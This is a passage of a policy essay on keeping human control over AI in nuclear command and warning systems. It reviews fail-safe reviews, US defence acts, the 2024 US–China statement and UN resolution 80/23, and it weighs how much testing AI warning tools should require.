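The Federation of American Scientists' framework would apply to individual AI systems. It would test operators, measure how often a model invents false content, and simulate attacks on the model and its users. Strategic Command, three other defence offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, would write the framework together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

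These organisations have the necessary expertise and access, but Strategic Command would be assessing tools it wants to use. The framework also has no pass thresholds. It would be stronger if an independent body set them and could stop a deployment.

Fail-safe reviews would examine a state's nuclear forces as a whole. The European Leadership Network (2025) traces the term to a US Air Force plan under which bombers could take off on alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so the system was safe if the order failed to arrive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* now uses "fail-safe review" for a periodic search for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use.

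Congress required a new American review of this kind in the defence act for 2022. It told the defence secretary to set up an independent committee to examine nuclear weapons, attack-warning systems, and nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The review's aims included preventing nuclear use after a false warning. It was under way in October 2024, when British officials and experts met a delegation in London to discuss it. They noted that other nuclear-armed states could hold their own reviews without a treaty or verification, according to the European Leadership Network.

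Earlier American inquiries did similar work on a smaller scale. Hart and Goldwater, GAO and the Defense Science Board had access that outsiders lacked, and they traced failures to causes such as a faulty chip, misplaced test data and a skipped check. But each investigated only after something had gone wrong. A regular review might find weaknesses before they cause failures.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams called for fail-safe reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed state. Previous reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she argues that AI may undermine both assumptions. She also wants the reviews to extend beyond NC3 to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and other work that shapes what leaders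 believe. That wider scope makes sense given the danger from AI-written reports, but a review every few years could not keep up with software that engineers retrain every few months.

Kimball's proposals depend more on agreement between states. He suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Federation of American Scientists used "firebreak" to mean a review before a tool moves into a more sensitive role. Kimball's firebreaks might stop a program from changing missile readiness, but they would not stop a misleading confidence score from reaching a president. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would leave more time to find such an error.

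In November 2026 the Arms Control Association published a feature on mitigating the risks of AI in nuclear operations. Another feature in the same issue, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The rules now in force do not do this.

### The rules in force

| Rule | What it covers | Legal force | Does it cover warning data? |
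|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2022 | An independent review of weapons, NC3 and attack warning | Law | Yes, but only through a review |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy | Not explicitly |
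| US defence act for 2026 | Planning for advanced AI and assessment of AI models | Law | Perhaps, through general rules for military AI |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight of NC3 | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |

On 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording rules out letting a machine decide, but it does not define human control or provide a way to check it. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, hoped that the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would begin turning the principle into concrete measures. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI later that month. The dialogue could cover warning data, but an agreement to talk does not set limits on those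 data.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 is more detailed. As the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes it, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the way weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision. The item on validating messages covers orders sent down to the crews, not warning data sent up to the president. Dual phenomenology could count as a nuclear safeguard on a generous reading, but the section sets no test for it.

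Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the section as allowing AI in early warning while keeping people in charge of using nuclear weapons. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the section, so its description is good evidence of what the section's supporters intended.

The defence act for 2026 deals with military AI more broadly. According to Lawfare, it creates a committee of senior officials to forecast the development of AI and propose ways to reduce its risks. According to LawAI, the act also includes a framework for assessing AI models and "digital sandboxes", or isolated places to try them out. The Pentagon could use a sandbox for the kind of trial described above.

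The UN General Assembly went further in wording, though its resolutions do not bind states. Its *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The preamble mentions hallucinations, misleading outputs and shorter decision times, so the sponsors were clearly concerned with more than launch authority.

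At the United Nations on 1 December 2025, 118 states voted for the resolution, nine voted against it and 44 abstained. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia had already voted against it in committee. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that no nuclear-weapon state supported it. The vote therefore shows more about what most other governments want than about what nuclear-armed states will accept.

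It also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but whether the Assembly has voted on a successor is unclear. That October, India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, as PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports. At a December conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 countries that have ratified the nuclear ban treaty called for keeping nuclear weapons under human control (Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026)).

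### A human decision based on a machine's mistake

Suppose a data-fusion program misclassifies glare as missiles and filters out the satellite view that would have exposed the error. An officer reads the result to the president, who deliberates, decides to retaliate and confirms the order with a code. Crews authenticate the order and turn their keys. This launch complies with the US–China statement because a human decided on it, even though it starts a nuclear war over a false alarm.

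An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping AI from taking control of the weapons does little to reduce the real risks of unintended launch. Shanahan likewise thinks the most consequential danger may come from AI that changes what commanders believe. A pledge to keep AI from controlling the weapons still has value, since it rules out a machine that could launch without anyone's consent.

Governments have already drafted language that could narrow this gap. Britain, France and the United States promised in a 2022 paper for the UN to keep people involved both in informing a decision to use nuclear weapons and in carrying it out. That promise is much the same as the one in that year's American Nuclear Posture Review. Shanahan points out that the UN paper does not mention AI. He adds that the State Department put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI, but that the final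 version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Even the word "informing" would need a practical definition. A rule might require warning centres to keep the direct sensor readings available, tell the president which conclusions came from AI, and count sources as one if a single program has combined them. Officers could check in an exercise whether each requirement is met.

### How strict the rules should be

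The argument for strict rules is that a government can withdraw a bad program after a false alarm, but it would be too late to do so after a nuclear war. Staff who depend on a program may also lose the skill to work without it, so removing it later could be harder than refusing it at the start.

The argument against delay is that it leaves existing dangers in place. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could improve planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety, meaning the safety, security and control of the weapons, while people still make the critical decisions. A ban on all AI in NC3 would block even a program that only reported a failing radar. Defining "oversight" as human approval of every automated step would also rule out much of the ordinary software that already processes warning data.

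How much testing a program needs depends on how likely it is to do harm and how much harm it could do. Suppose serious false alarms occur once every ten years on average. A good program would halve that rate, a bad one would double it, and officials would need a five-year trial to find out which they had. Over those five years, installing the program without a trial would prevent an average of 0.25 false alarms if it was good and add 0.5 if it was bad. Skipping the trial would therefore be expected to reduce false alarms only if the program had more than a two-in-three chance of being good. Few developers could justify that much confidence without running the trial.

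A maintenance tool's mistakes are usually easy to correct, so a short trial and continued routine checks would be enough. For a tool that alters a warning, the rules should require a comparison with the existing system rather than proof that the tool will never miss an attack, a standard the existing system has never met.
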